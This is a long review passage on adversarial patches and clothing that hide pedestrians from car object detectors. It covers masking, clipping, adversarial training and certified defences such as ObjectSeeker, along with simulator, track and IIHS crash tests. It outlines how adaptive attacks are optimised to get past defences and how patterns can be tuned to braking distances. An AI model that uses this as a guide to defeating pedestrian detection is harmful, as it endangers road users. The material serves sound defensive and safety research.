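If a carmaker learns of a pattern that hides people from its detector, it can change the detector until the pattern stops working, but the next attacker may have a better pattern that still works. Some researchers have therefore designed detectors for which they can prove that no pattern up to a certain size will hide certain people. So far, most defences without such a proof have done badly against patterns that cover whole outfits, and the proofs apply to only a small share of people when the patch is on the person.

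### Four families of defence

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences into four families. Each family relies on some property of the patch, so an attacker who knows the defence also knows which property to avoid.

| Family | How it works | Assumption about the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and masking the patch | Software looks for suspicious regions and blanks, smooths or repaints them before the detector runs | It looks different from the rest of the scene |
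| Clipping unusual features | Software caps unusually large values inside the network | It works by producing such values |
| Adversarial training | The detector trains on attacked images with the correct boxes | It has enough in common with the attacks used in training |
| Protective frame | An optimised border around every image counteracts the patch | It affects the detector much as the patches used to design the border do |

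Among the masking defences, Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) dampens regions where colours change sharply between neighbouring pixels. Jedi looks for small areas whose pixels are unusually hard to predict and paints over them. SAC and NAPGuard use neural networks trained to recognise patches. All of these defences risk treating ordinary clothes as patches. When Zhang and colleagues dressed a computer-generated person in a random, unoptimised texture, adding SAC lowered the AP of Faster R-CNN from 88.5 to 48.5.

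Masking can work well against ready-made patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. The average AP for people was 30.7 without a defence and 76.5 with the best one, NutNet, which masks blocks that look unlike its clean training images. Patches that resemble ordinary pictures got past most of the defences. But these patches were weak, since undefended detectors still had an AP of 71 to 73 against them, compared with 34 to 44 against three noisier designs.

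*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) repaints the whole image with an image generator, compares the result with the original and keeps the repainted version only where the two differ strongly. Ma and colleagues tested it by filming a person with a printed patch about 30 centimetres square attached to them. Indoors, the defence cut the patch's attack success rate from 99% to 20% against YOLOv3 and from 42% to 2% against Faster R-CNN. They counted the person as missed whenever the detector's confidence score was below 0.9, a high threshold that tends to raise all four figures.

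Speed is a problem for many of these methods. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on a data-centre chip, and a car at 30 km/h travels 2.7 metres in that time. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, NutNet took 71 milliseconds per image, or about 14 images a second. PAD, another masking method with good results, takes about 30 seconds per image.

### A patch one and a half times as large

Most tests of defences use a patch whose edge is 0.2 times the diagonal of the box around the person, or about 38 centimetres for someone 1.8 metres tall and 60 centimetres wide. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence that works at this size also works against larger patches. They chose Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), which caps the size of the values inside the network and doesn't depend on patch size.

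They pasted patches onto photographs of people and enlarged the patches in steps up to 1.5 times the usual edge length, or 57 centimetres on the same person. At each size they used one patch optimised against the ordinary detector and one optimised with the clipping switched on. The number of pixels in the pattern stayed the same, so enlarging a patch didn't give the attacker more pixel colours to choose.

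At the usual patch size, the undefended detector had an AP of 37.3 and the defended one had at least 53 against every patch. At 1.5 times that size, the defended detector did no better against its strongest patch than the undefended detector did. A larger patch defeated the defence only if it was designed with the clipping in mind. Against patches designed without accounting for it, the AP stayed above 60 at every size. Larger patches may succeed because they can keep each value below the cap and make up for it by affecting more of the image.

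A robustness claim based on the usual test would hold for a 38-centimetre patch but not for a 57-centimetre one. Carrying a board that size would attract attention, but a shirt and trousers cover more of the body and look far more normal.

### One outfit and nine defences

Zhang and colleagues therefore optimised a texture for a shirt and trousers by lowering the scores of three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: the ordinary detector, an adversarially trained one and one with FNC. They also shifted the texture randomly on the simulated body so that it would work on wearers of different shapes. Two people, aged 22 to 28 and 178 to 188 centimetres tall, wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle in front of the camera. The attack counted as successful in a frame if no box with a score above 0.5 matched the wearer at an IoU of 0.5.

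The table compares this outfit with one made only for the undefended detector.

| Defence | Family | ASR, clothes made for the undefended detector | ASR, clothes made for three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | Adversarial training | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| IDBD | Masking | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| UDF | Frame | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| LGS | Masking | 28.12% | 82.81% |
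| Jedi | Masking | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| APE | Clipping | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| SAC | Masking | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | Masking | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| FNC | Clipping | 95.31% | 98.44% |

(The paper's abstract gives the ASR against the undefended detector as 96.06%.)

The detector missed the wearers of the second outfit in at least 64.84% of frames, whichever of the nine defences was used. Seven of these defences were not used in designing the clothes, so an attack designed against one of them might succeed more often. For all four outfits in the study, the attack success rate was exactly the same with SAC or NAPGuard as with no defence, which suggests that these two defences found nothing to remove.

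Ordinary misses can't explain the result for adversarial training, because the same detector missed the wearers of the first outfit in only 5.47% of frames. Badly fitting boxes, which count as misses, may explain part of it. The results are enough to refute a claim that any of these defences protects Faster R-CNN against printed clothing in general, but two wearers are too few to estimate how many people the clothes would hide.

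The defences generally did best when the wearer was side-on to the camera, where less of the pattern is visible. From the front, the ASR was above 80% for all of them. Averaged over all angles, the ASR fell with distance for most defences, though not for adversarial training or Jedi, and stayed above 20% at every distance tested. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained detector is worse at finding small objects, which would be a serious weakness in a car that has to detect people 22 metres away.

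### Attackers who know about the defence

Testing the adversarially trained detector only with attacks that ignore its defence would make it look far more robust than it is. Clothes designed to fool the undefended detector hid their wearers from the adversarially trained one in 5.47% of frames, and clothes designed for the detector with FNC did so in 7.81%. Clothes designed for the adversarially trained detector itself hid their wearers in 76.56% of frames.

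An adaptive attack is one that a tester optimises against the defended detector, with knowledge of the defence. The only change is in what the program tries to lower:

ordinary attack: score of detector(image with pattern)

adaptive attack: score of detector(defence(image with pattern))

LGS, for example, removes noisy patterns. The attacker can get around it by adding a penalty for sharp colour changes, so that the program searches for a smooth pattern that still lowers the score.

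Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC but had little effect on PAD. They attribute this to the large, complicated model inside PAD, which makes it hard to calculate which colour changes would help the attacker. This is a weak basis for a safety claim, because it shows only that current search methods struggle to find a pattern that works, and a better method might find one.

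Their explanation for Jedi is stronger. To evade it, a patch has to avoid hard-to-predict detail, which makes the patch less effective. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested Jedi against adaptive patches and found that it raised the AP of Faster R-CNN from 37.3 to 64.4. However, the AP was only 2.3 against an adaptive repeating texture that covered the clothes. Avoiding such detail seems to weaken the attack much less when the pattern can cover the whole body.

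### Training on patches

The adversarially trained detector in the clothing experiment had never seen a patch in training. Its designers had used faint noise spread over the entire image, which changed each colour value by at most 4/255 of its range. PBCAT is a training method aimed at patches and clothing that someone could actually print. Like other adversarial training, it looks for detector settings that keep the worst case small:

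quantity to minimise = average, over training images, of the largest error that an allowed attack can cause

Finding the largest error exactly would take far too long, so the program improves the attack a little each time it improves the detector. It gives each labelled object a 50% chance of carrying a square patch, placed at random so that the detector can't use the patch to locate the box. It then divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half that affect the detector's error most. Finally, it adds faint noise over the whole image.

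Li, Zhu and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN against adaptive versions of three digital attacks and reported average precision (AP) for people.

| Training | No attack | Patch by Thys and colleagues | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With faint noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

This is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy on normal photographs. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the version with faint noise. Unlike masking, the method adds no computation once the detector is in a car, because the finished network is no larger than before.

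Both ingredients were necessary. With ordinary square patches but no faint noise, the AP against the repeating texture was only 1.6. In another version, Li, Zhu and colleagues doubled the edge length of the training patches, and the AP against the same texture fell from 50.8 to 24.6. They suspect that very large patches hide so much of the person that the detector has little left to learn from. A carmaker therefore can't assume that training on coat-sized patches will protect a detector against coats with adversarial patterns.

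The method also worked less evenly on other detectors. With FCOS, the AP was 55.1 against the repeating texture but 26.0 against the camouflage. With DN-DETR, it was 16.8 against the texture and 56.8 against the camouflage.

Scores would probably be lower against stronger attacks. The version trained with faint noise had an AP of 30.5 and 39.6 against the two kinds of clothing in this study. Zhang and colleagues tested the same training method against a texture that didn't have to repeat or look like camouflage, and its AP was 5.97. The freer texture probably explains much of that gap, though differences in image size may explain some of it. Their nine defences did not include PBCAT, so its scores of 60.2 and 56.4 may also depend on the restrictions on the pattern.

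In the physical test of PBCAT, Li, Zhu and colleagues ran the new detector on four existing videos of people in adversarial clothing, and it detected the people in most frames. The clothes predate the detector, so nobody had optimised them against it. They argue that digital tests are sufficient because attacks usually work less well in print. Attacks do usually weaken in print, but the ranking of defences can differ between digital and physical tests. Jedi was the best of the nine defences in the digital test of the three-detector texture but only fifth best against the printed clothes.

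### How a proof works

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within a stated threat model can hide a particular object. The proof covers every possible pattern, including those designed by someone who knows exactly how the defence works. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first such defence for object detectors. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) then certified far more objects with a simpler method, detecting objects in parts of the image that the patch can't have touched.

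ObjectSeeker works with any existing detector and processes each image as follows:

1. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps sides. This produces 120 masked images.
2. It also runs the detector on the complete image.
3. It discards a box from a masked image if more than 60% of the box lies inside a box of the same class from the complete image, because the two probably show the same object.
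4. It merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and reports them together with the boxes from the complete image.

Suppose a pedestrian carries a patch on the left side of the body. One of the vertical lines passes just to the right of the patch. When ObjectSeeker blanks out everything to the left of that line, the patch is gone and the right side of the pedestrian remains. If the detector recognises a person from that side, it will do so whatever pattern the attacker printed.

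The attacker can still interfere with the third step. By making the detector report a false box in the complete image, a patch could cause ObjectSeeker to discard the good box. But the false box must cover more than 60% of the good one, so it usually covers part of the pedestrian too. Xiang and colleagues prove that some reported box always covers more than this share of the true box:

guaranteed share = (0.6 × area of the good box − area of the good box outside the true box) / area of the true box

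If the true box has an area of 100 and the good box has an area of 50 and lies entirely inside it, the guaranteed share is 0.6 × 50 / 100, or 30%. If 35 of the good box's 50 units lie outside the true box, the result is negative and there is no guarantee.

A program certifies an object in a test image if, for every possible patch position, it finds a masked image that removes the whole patch and still gives a positive guaranteed share. Certified recall is the fraction of all labelled objects that are certified.

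### What ObjectSeeker guarantees

Xiang and colleagues considered a single square patch that covers 1% of the image. The table gives their results with the detector YOLOR. KITTI contains images of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists taken from a car, and the other two collections contain everyday photographs. "Far" means that the patch is more than 10% of the image's width and height away from the object.

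| Images | AP without defence | AP with ObjectSeeker | Certified recall, patch far away | Certified recall, patch close by | Certified recall, patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 93.2 | 92.9 | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| PASCAL VOC | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

The loss of AP on normal images is small. On KITTI, *DetectorGuard* certified only 24.2%, 8.3% and 0.7% of objects for the three patch positions, even though certification didn't require the correct class.

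These figures supply what experiments with printed patterns lack, an upper limit on the worst case:

miss rate with a tested pattern ≤ worst miss rate within the threat model ≤ 1 − certified recall

A patch far away from the object, such as one on a wall, can make at most 17.7% of the KITTI objects disappear. For a patch on the object, the limit is 89.7%. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an attack that hides nine out of ten pedestrians, though it doesn't show that such an attack exists.

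An engineer can also use the certificate to state a confidence level. For each pedestrian in the test images, the program either proves that no allowed pattern can hide them or gives an inconclusive result. The engineer can count certified pedestrians in the same way as pedestrians detected in fog, and cautiously treat the rest as missed. The calculation again assumes that the test images represent the roads in the claim. KITTI's figures combine three kinds of object, so a claim about pedestrians would need a separate count.

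An object counts as detected here if a box overlaps it at all, which is a weak requirement. This is why certified recall on KITTI can reach 82.3% at a threshold where the detector finds only 80% of objects under the usual matching rule. A box covering the whole image would also count, although it would not help a car locate the person. On PASCAL VOC, certified recall for patches on the object averaged only 4.35% across requirements ranging from any overlap to nearly complete coverage. Xiang and colleagues also designed a version that guarantees an IoU of 0.5, but only for patches far from the object.

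### One per cent of the image

A patch that covers 1% of the image can be large enough to hide a distant pedestrian completely, in which case no method can detect them. For a camera with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and a 60-degree field of view, 1% of the image is a square of 144 × 144 pixels, which corresponds to a board 1.9 metres wide at a distance of 22 metres. A 40-centimetre patch at the same distance covers only about 0.04% of the image.

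The low certified recall for patches on the object is therefore partly due to a threat model that allows the attacker too large a patch on distant objects. Xiang and colleagues note that 47.2% of the objects in COCO are smaller than the patch. A threat model that fixes the patch's physical size, for example at 40 centimetres, would suit a claim about pedestrians better and might give a much higher certified recall. The size of the gain is unknown because Xiang and colleagues tested no single patch smaller than 1%.

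Clothing is a more basic problem. Through the same camera, a person 1.8 metres tall and 50 centimetres wide covers 0.25% of the image at 22 metres, well below 1%. But if the pattern covers the shirt and trousers, any line with the whole pattern on one side has little more than the head or feet on the other. The guarantee then depends on whether the detector recognises a person from those parts alone. A patch that is small compared with the image can therefore still be too large for the proof if it leaves too little of the person visible.

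The assumption of a single patch also fails when several people carry patches. Ma and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker on photographs in which everyone carried a patch. The AP, averaged over Faster R-CNN and DETR, was 49.7 with ObjectSeeker and 70.4 with no defence. Xiang and colleagues extended the method to two patches of 0.5% each by combining masks in pairs, and certified 5.1% of objects with patches on them. They could check only a small sample of the possible pairs of positions, so this figure is an estimate rather than a proof.

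The method needs a lot of computation because the detector has to process 121 images instead of one. Xiang and colleagues cut the processing time to 40 milliseconds, or 25 images a second, by using ten lines in each direction, smaller images and eight graphics cards, with little loss of certified recall. They also suggest using the method on only some frames, which would leave the others without a guarantee.

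### Newer certificates

Recent work removes some of these limits, though not yet the problem of clothing. *CertMask* (2025) uses less computation to calculate a set of masks that is sure to cover the patch, but the patch's size must be known. It leaves patches of unknown size and video to future work. *MRCert* (2026) provides certificates for images that already contain a patch, as a car in traffic would need. ObjectSeeker's certification works only on test data because it needs a clean image and the correct boxes.

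Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, studied traffic-sign classifiers. An ordinary network had a certified accuracy of at most 4.8%, because the masks often covered the small symbol in the middle of the sign and left the network nothing to recognise. Training on masked signs raised certified accuracy to 60.0% with the same proof. Training a pedestrian detector on partly masked people might help in a similar way, but pedestrians, unlike signs, look different depending on what they wear.

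Saxena and Verma also attacked the improved classifier with actual patches, and it was right 85.7% of the time. If those patches were within the certified size, its accuracy against the best possible patch is between 60.0% and 85.7%. The proof gives only a lower bound, because the classifier may also withstand patches in cases the proof doesn't cover, and the attack gives only an upper bound, because a better patch may exist.

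### What a defence costs an attacker

Someone choosing a defence today could reasonably prefer one without a proof. Zheng and colleagues tested YOLOv3 against a known attack with one patch per image. Its AP was 32.2 without a defence, 69.2 with the certified defence ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. Li, Zhu and colleagues also object that certified methods are slow and work only against very small changes. If most attackers download a pattern and print it, NutNet or PBCAT will stop more of them than ObjectSeeker.

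A defence can also make an attack much harder. Clothes made for an ordinary Faster R-CNN were almost useless against the adversarially trained version, so the attacker needs a copy of the defended detector or a good imitation. Patches made for an ordinary Faster R-CNN had even less effect on PBCAT, whose AP against two such attacks was 90.9 and 86.3. A small patch may no longer be enough, so the attacker has to make a whole outfit. Even an outfit that fools the detector may not prevent emergency braking if the car also has radar.

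Defences can improve as new attacks appear. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a collection with 94 types of patches, and its AP against the T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues rose from 34.3 to 64.5, although that pattern was not in the collection. A carmaker that updates its detectors regularly could make existing adversarial clothing ineffective, provided the new version has different weaknesses.

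But most of this effort falls on the person who designs the pattern. Once the pattern is online, anyone else only has to print it. The outfit designed by Zhang and colleagues also shows that an attacker can prepare for several versions of a detector at once, and for defences the attacker never tested.

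## Tests of the whole braking system in simulation, on tracks and on roads

A car whose detector misses a pedestrian in one frame can still stop in time. The next image arrives a fraction of a second later, tracking software keeps a record of people the detector has already found, and the car may have radar as well as a camera. But a short run of misses at the wrong distance can cause a collision. Miss rates and attack success rates per frame don't show whether the car will stop in time, so some researchers test everything from the image to the brakes, using driving simulators, test tracks with dummies, and records of crashes on public roads.

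### From missed frames to a missed pedestrian

A tracker links the detector's boxes from one frame to the next. It starts a track only after the detector has found the same object in several consecutive frames, which keeps out most false boxes. It deletes the track only after several consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of three trackers. They need three or four detections in a row to start a track but differ greatly in how long they keep it.

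Take a car travelling at 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second, that can brake at 6 m/s²:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 15.6² / 12 ≈ 20 m

If its camera takes 20 images a second, the car moves 0.78 metres between frames.

| Tracker | Missed frames before it deletes a track | Distance the car covers in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware.AI (open-source driving software) | 5 | 3.9 m |
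| Baidu Apollo (open-source driving software) | 6 | 4.7 m |
| Tracker from a research paper | 40 | 31 m |

Suppose the car is tracking a pedestrian 40 metres ahead when the detector starts to miss them in every frame. With Apollo's setting, the tracker has deleted the track by the time the car is 35 metres away, and the car passes its braking point without slowing down. With the 40-frame setting, the track still exists at 20 metres and the car begins to brake. The tracker deletes the track 15 frames later, when the car has slowed to about 25 mph. The outcome then depends on whether the software completes an emergency stop once begun.

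Scattered misses do much less harm than consecutive ones. If the detector misses half of all frames at random, the chance that it misses six given frames in a row is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. With a miss rate of 90%, the chance is 53% for six frames and 1.5% for 40. However, a system that remembers objects for 40 frames also keeps a false object for two seconds, and braking for a false object can cause a crash.

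A tracker can't follow someone the detector has never found, so it doesn't help if a pattern hides its wearer from the start. Misses very close to the car matter less, because by then the car is either already braking or unable to stop in time, although late braking still lowers the impact speed. An attacker therefore has to hide the wearer over a range of distances that begins just beyond the braking distance.

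### Stop signs and T-shirts in a simulator

Wang and colleagues examined whether published attacks work in that range. They began with stop signs. They printed full-size signs with patterns from three earlier attacks, filmed them from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found the sign on each stretch of road. They then ran a simulated car that received the sign's true position, except that the software randomly deleted it as often as the detectors had missed the sign on that stretch. The rest of the car's software included a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and the speed control of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

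Averaged over all distances, the patterns hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the attack and detector. None made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. In one case, a car at 30 mph needed about 15 metres to stop, and YOLOv3 still detected the attacked sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If misses at that rate were independent, YOLOv3 would miss the sign in six frames in a row about once in a million attempts.

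The 71% figure overstates the attack's strength. It comes from YOLOv2, which couldn't detect an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the nine stretches of road, YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign in 66% of frames and the attacked one in 71%, so the pattern hid only about 14% of what the detector would otherwise have found. The experiment is good evidence that an attack with a high success rate per frame can be harmless, but it doesn't show that a car can withstand an attack that actually hides 71% of signs at every distance. Each combination of attack and speed also had only ten runs, and ten runs without a violation rule out only violation rates above 26% at 95% confidence.

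The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph, a car braking at 3.4 m/s² needs 36 metres to stop, compared with 20 metres under harder braking. One of the attacks on YOLOv5 had almost no effect below 20 metres but hid the sign in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 metres. This attack caused no violations with the harder braking, but with the gentler braking it caused them in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's.

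Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for a moving car. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns with all sizes of sign equally often. But an object of height L at distance D appears s = f × L / D pixels tall, where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels. At a steady speed, the car spends the same time on every metre of road, which means that

number of frames in which the object is s pixels tall ∝ 1 / s²

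Four times as many frames show the object at a height of 50 pixels as at 100, and the redesigned attack uses sizes in these proportions. It also leaves out distances too short for the car to stop and distances at which the detector misses the object even without an attack. Each change alone raised the average violation rate from zero to between 20% and 28%, and the two together raised it to about 70%.

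Finally, they replaced the sign with a pedestrian wearing Xu and colleagues' adversarial T-shirt. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, first with the existing pattern and then with the redesigned one.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20%, then 50% | 0%, then 50% | 0%, then 70% |
| 30 mph | 100%, then 100% | 50%, then 100% | 10%, then 80% |
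| 35 mph | 100%, then 100% | 80%, then 100% | 60%, then 90% |

The average is 47% for the existing pattern and 82% for the redesigned one. Even the existing T-shirt, which was not designed with braking distances in mind, therefore caused collisions in the same simulator where the existing stop-sign attacks had failed. It stayed effective closer to the car, hiding its wearer from YOLOv3 in 32% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, compared with 13% for a stop-sign attack on the same detector. The redesigned T-shirt reached 88%.

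These collision rates probably overstate what a printed shirt could do. Wang and colleagues pasted the pattern into their videos digitally, but Xu and colleagues found that a real camera could not capture their printed pattern clearly beyond 7 metres. The results also include no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. This omission matters most for YOLOv2, which was already poor at finding ordinary signs at the distances where a car has to start braking, and which led to a collision in every run at 30 and 35 mph with either shirt. Without YOLOv2, the average collision rates are 33% and 82%.

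Another weakness is that the simulation deletes each detection independently, whereas Zhou and colleagues found with real clothing that misses come in long runs. Long runs of misses make a tracker more likely to lose a pedestrian, but long runs of detections make it easier to start a track, so the true collision rate could be higher or lower than the simulated one. The detectors were also old, the attacker had a copy of each, and the simulated car had no second sensor to check the camera.

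Given the T-shirt result, a safety argument can't simply assume that tracking will make up for detections missed during frame-level attacks. It may do so for a particular car at a particular speed, but with YOLOv3 and the existing shirt, the same software's collision rate rose from zero at 25 mph to 80% at 35 mph.

### Braking on a second sensor

Radar or lidar could stop the car even if the camera is fooled. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, estimated how much such a backup helps. They ran OpenPilot in a simulator and imitated a patch attack by adding 10 to 38 metres to its measurement of the distance to the vehicle ahead. They based this range on errors that patches had caused in earlier work.

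Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed, to decide when to act. A car closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 20 metres ahead has 2 seconds left. If the estimated distance is 38 metres too long, the car appears to have 5.8 seconds, and the system brakes too late or not at all.

Without safeguards, all 120 runs with this attack ended in an accident. The safeguards prevented the following shares:

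| Safeguard | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the false distance | 19% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% |
| Driver, limits on control commands, and emergency braking that uses the false distance | 51% |
| Emergency braking that uses an independent sensor | 100% |

The gap between 19% and 100% is a strong reason to keep emergency braking separate from the camera that an attacker can fool. But the 100% result depends largely on the simulation's assumption that the independent sensor always gives the true distance. The targets were also vehicles, and a radar that measures the distance to a car well may be worse at finding a pedestrian.

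Safeguards can also interfere with each other. When an attack falsified both the distance and the curve of the lane, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding the command limits and emergency braking lowered this to between 50% and 52%. Chen and colleagues blame the emergency braking, which overrides the driver. But the command limits seem at least as responsible, since a driver with those limits and no emergency braking prevented only 38%. Engineers therefore can't work out the combined benefit of safeguards without testing them together.

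### Clothes that make a car stop

An attacker may also want to make a car stop unnecessarily. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. Simlingo, a system that uses a language model to interpret the camera image, drove the car. It was the only one of the 27 driving systems they considered that reliably obeyed stop signs.

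One pedestrian wearing the whole picture on a T-shirt never stopped the car in ten runs. The T-shirt was much smaller than a stop sign, so Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues split the picture between two pedestrians who lined up from the camera's point of view. This also failed when the pedestrians stood still. When they walked along the pavement at about the speed of the slowing car, the picture stayed in view for longer and the car stopped in 5 of 10 runs.

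In the controls, the car also stopped in 3 of 10 runs when the two walkers wore an ordinary camellia with no hidden pattern, and in 1 of 10 when they wore plain shirts. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least as large as that between the 5 stops with the optimised pattern and the 1 with plain shirts would occur by chance about 14% of the time. For the 5 stops and the 3 with the ordinary flower, the figure is about 65%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the optimised pattern has more effect than an ordinary red flower. The ordinary flower even produced more stop-sign reports per pedestrian report than the optimised one (26 compared with 14).

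The importance of movement is better supported, since the same pattern on two pedestrians standing still stopped the car in none of ten runs. This fits how tracking works, because an error has to last to affect the car. The pattern also made Simlingo report pedestrians less often, which may matter more for their safety. Simlingo reported pedestrians 4.6 times per run on average when the two walkers wore plain shirts, 1.6 times when they wore the pattern and 0.9 times when they wore the ordinary flower. Nobody stepped into the road, so these runs don't show whether the car would have hit someone it failed to report.

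### Driving through corrupted images

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, applied image corruption filters to the camera images of a simulated car while it drove. DAVE-2, a network that controls steering and speed directly from the image, drove ten roads at five strengths of each filter, or 50 runs per filter, in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. A run succeeded if the car reached the end of the road in time without leaving its lane.

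They also tested a segmentation network with the same filters on still images. Without a filter, the average overlap (IoU) between predicted and true regions was 0.66. The car also completed every road in both simulators without a filter.

| Filter | Segmentation score | Successful runs, Udacity | Successful runs, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
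| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |

The snow filter hardly affected segmentation but made the car fail most of its runs in Udacity, while Poisson noise lowered the segmentation score by a quarter and barely affected the driving. A filter's effect on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on another, so a carmaker can't use a published robustness score for lane keeping or segmentation as evidence about pedestrian detection. Because segmentation and driving used different networks, these results don't prove that still-image tests of DAVE-2 itself would be misleading.

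The disagreement between the simulators is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use a simulated failure rate in a safety case. With the same snow filter, the car failed 70% of its runs in one simulator and 4% in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a separate copy of the network for each simulator, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, an engineer with only one simulator would have reached a very different conclusion about snow depending on which one it was.

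Computation speed also limits which corruptions these tests can include. At 30 frames a second, a filter has 33 milliseconds to finish before the next frame. If it takes longer, the car could fail because its images arrive late. Lambertenghi and colleagues left out zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds.

Training on filtered images helped the car in Udacity's own simulated weather. The success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 35% to 78% in snow. But it also rose from 64% to 78% in clear conditions, and the extra training included new roads, so some of the improvement may come from more training in general rather than from the filters.

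### Track tests with dummies

Track tests use the camera, detector, tracker and brakes of a car as sold, with the manufacturer's confidence threshold. Testers therefore don't have to assume how missed detections cluster or how hard the car can brake. But they can test only a small number of cars and situations, and they use a dummy as the pedestrian.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group backed by insurers, tested 23 cars at night in 2022. More than half either failed to detect a pedestrian dummy or slowed too late (Fortune, 2022). Kidd and Spivey (2025) then studied the effects of clothing and street lighting for the same institute in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 25 mph towards an adult dummy on a crossing.

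Kidd and Spivey dressed the dummy in black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. They tested each outfit with dipped headlights under three levels of street lighting, and repeated each test up to three times. They also tested the black clothes with full-beam headlights on an unlit road.

Of 167 trials, 59% ended in a collision. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction before impact in each condition. The table shows these figures for the two cars that usually hit the dummy.

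| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed at all for a dummy with reflective strips, whatever the lighting. Such strips help human drivers recognise a person, because the moving points of light trace the way a person walks. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole body. The clothing affected these two cars as an adversarial pattern is meant to, although nobody designed it to fool a detector.

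More light didn't always help either. The Honda slowed by 95% for a pedestrian in white clothes at 10 lux, but by only 62% at 20 lux, the level that US authorities recommend for crossings. Tests at only the darkest and brightest settings would have missed its best result.

The collision rate doesn't reflect the large differences in danger between collisions. A car that slows by 84% from 25 mph hits the dummy at about 4 mph, and one that doesn't slow hits it at full speed, yet both count as one collision. The overall rate of 59% also depends on which cars and outfits the testers picked, and would have been 86% without the Subaru, so it doesn't estimate how often cars on the road would hit someone at night.

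The Subaru failed to stop in only one of its 53 trials, when the dummy wore reflective strips at 10 lux. Its results show that a production car can cope with all of these outfits at this speed. If the trials were independent, the upper 95% confidence limit on its collision rate for this mix of conditions would be about 9%.

These results also suggest that a second sensor may not catch what the camera misses. Two of the three systems used radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two cars that did not respond to the reflective strips had radar. A track test can't show whether the radar failed to detect the dummy or the software discounted the radar's measurements, because that requires access to the car's internal data.

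Kidd and Spivey warn that the use of standard test dummies may encourage manufacturers to tune their systems to the dummies' appearance. In the usual IIHS test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Honda had earned the second-best rating, "advanced", in the institute's earlier night-time evaluation, but never slowed for the dummy in the reflective jacket. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testers vary the clothing.

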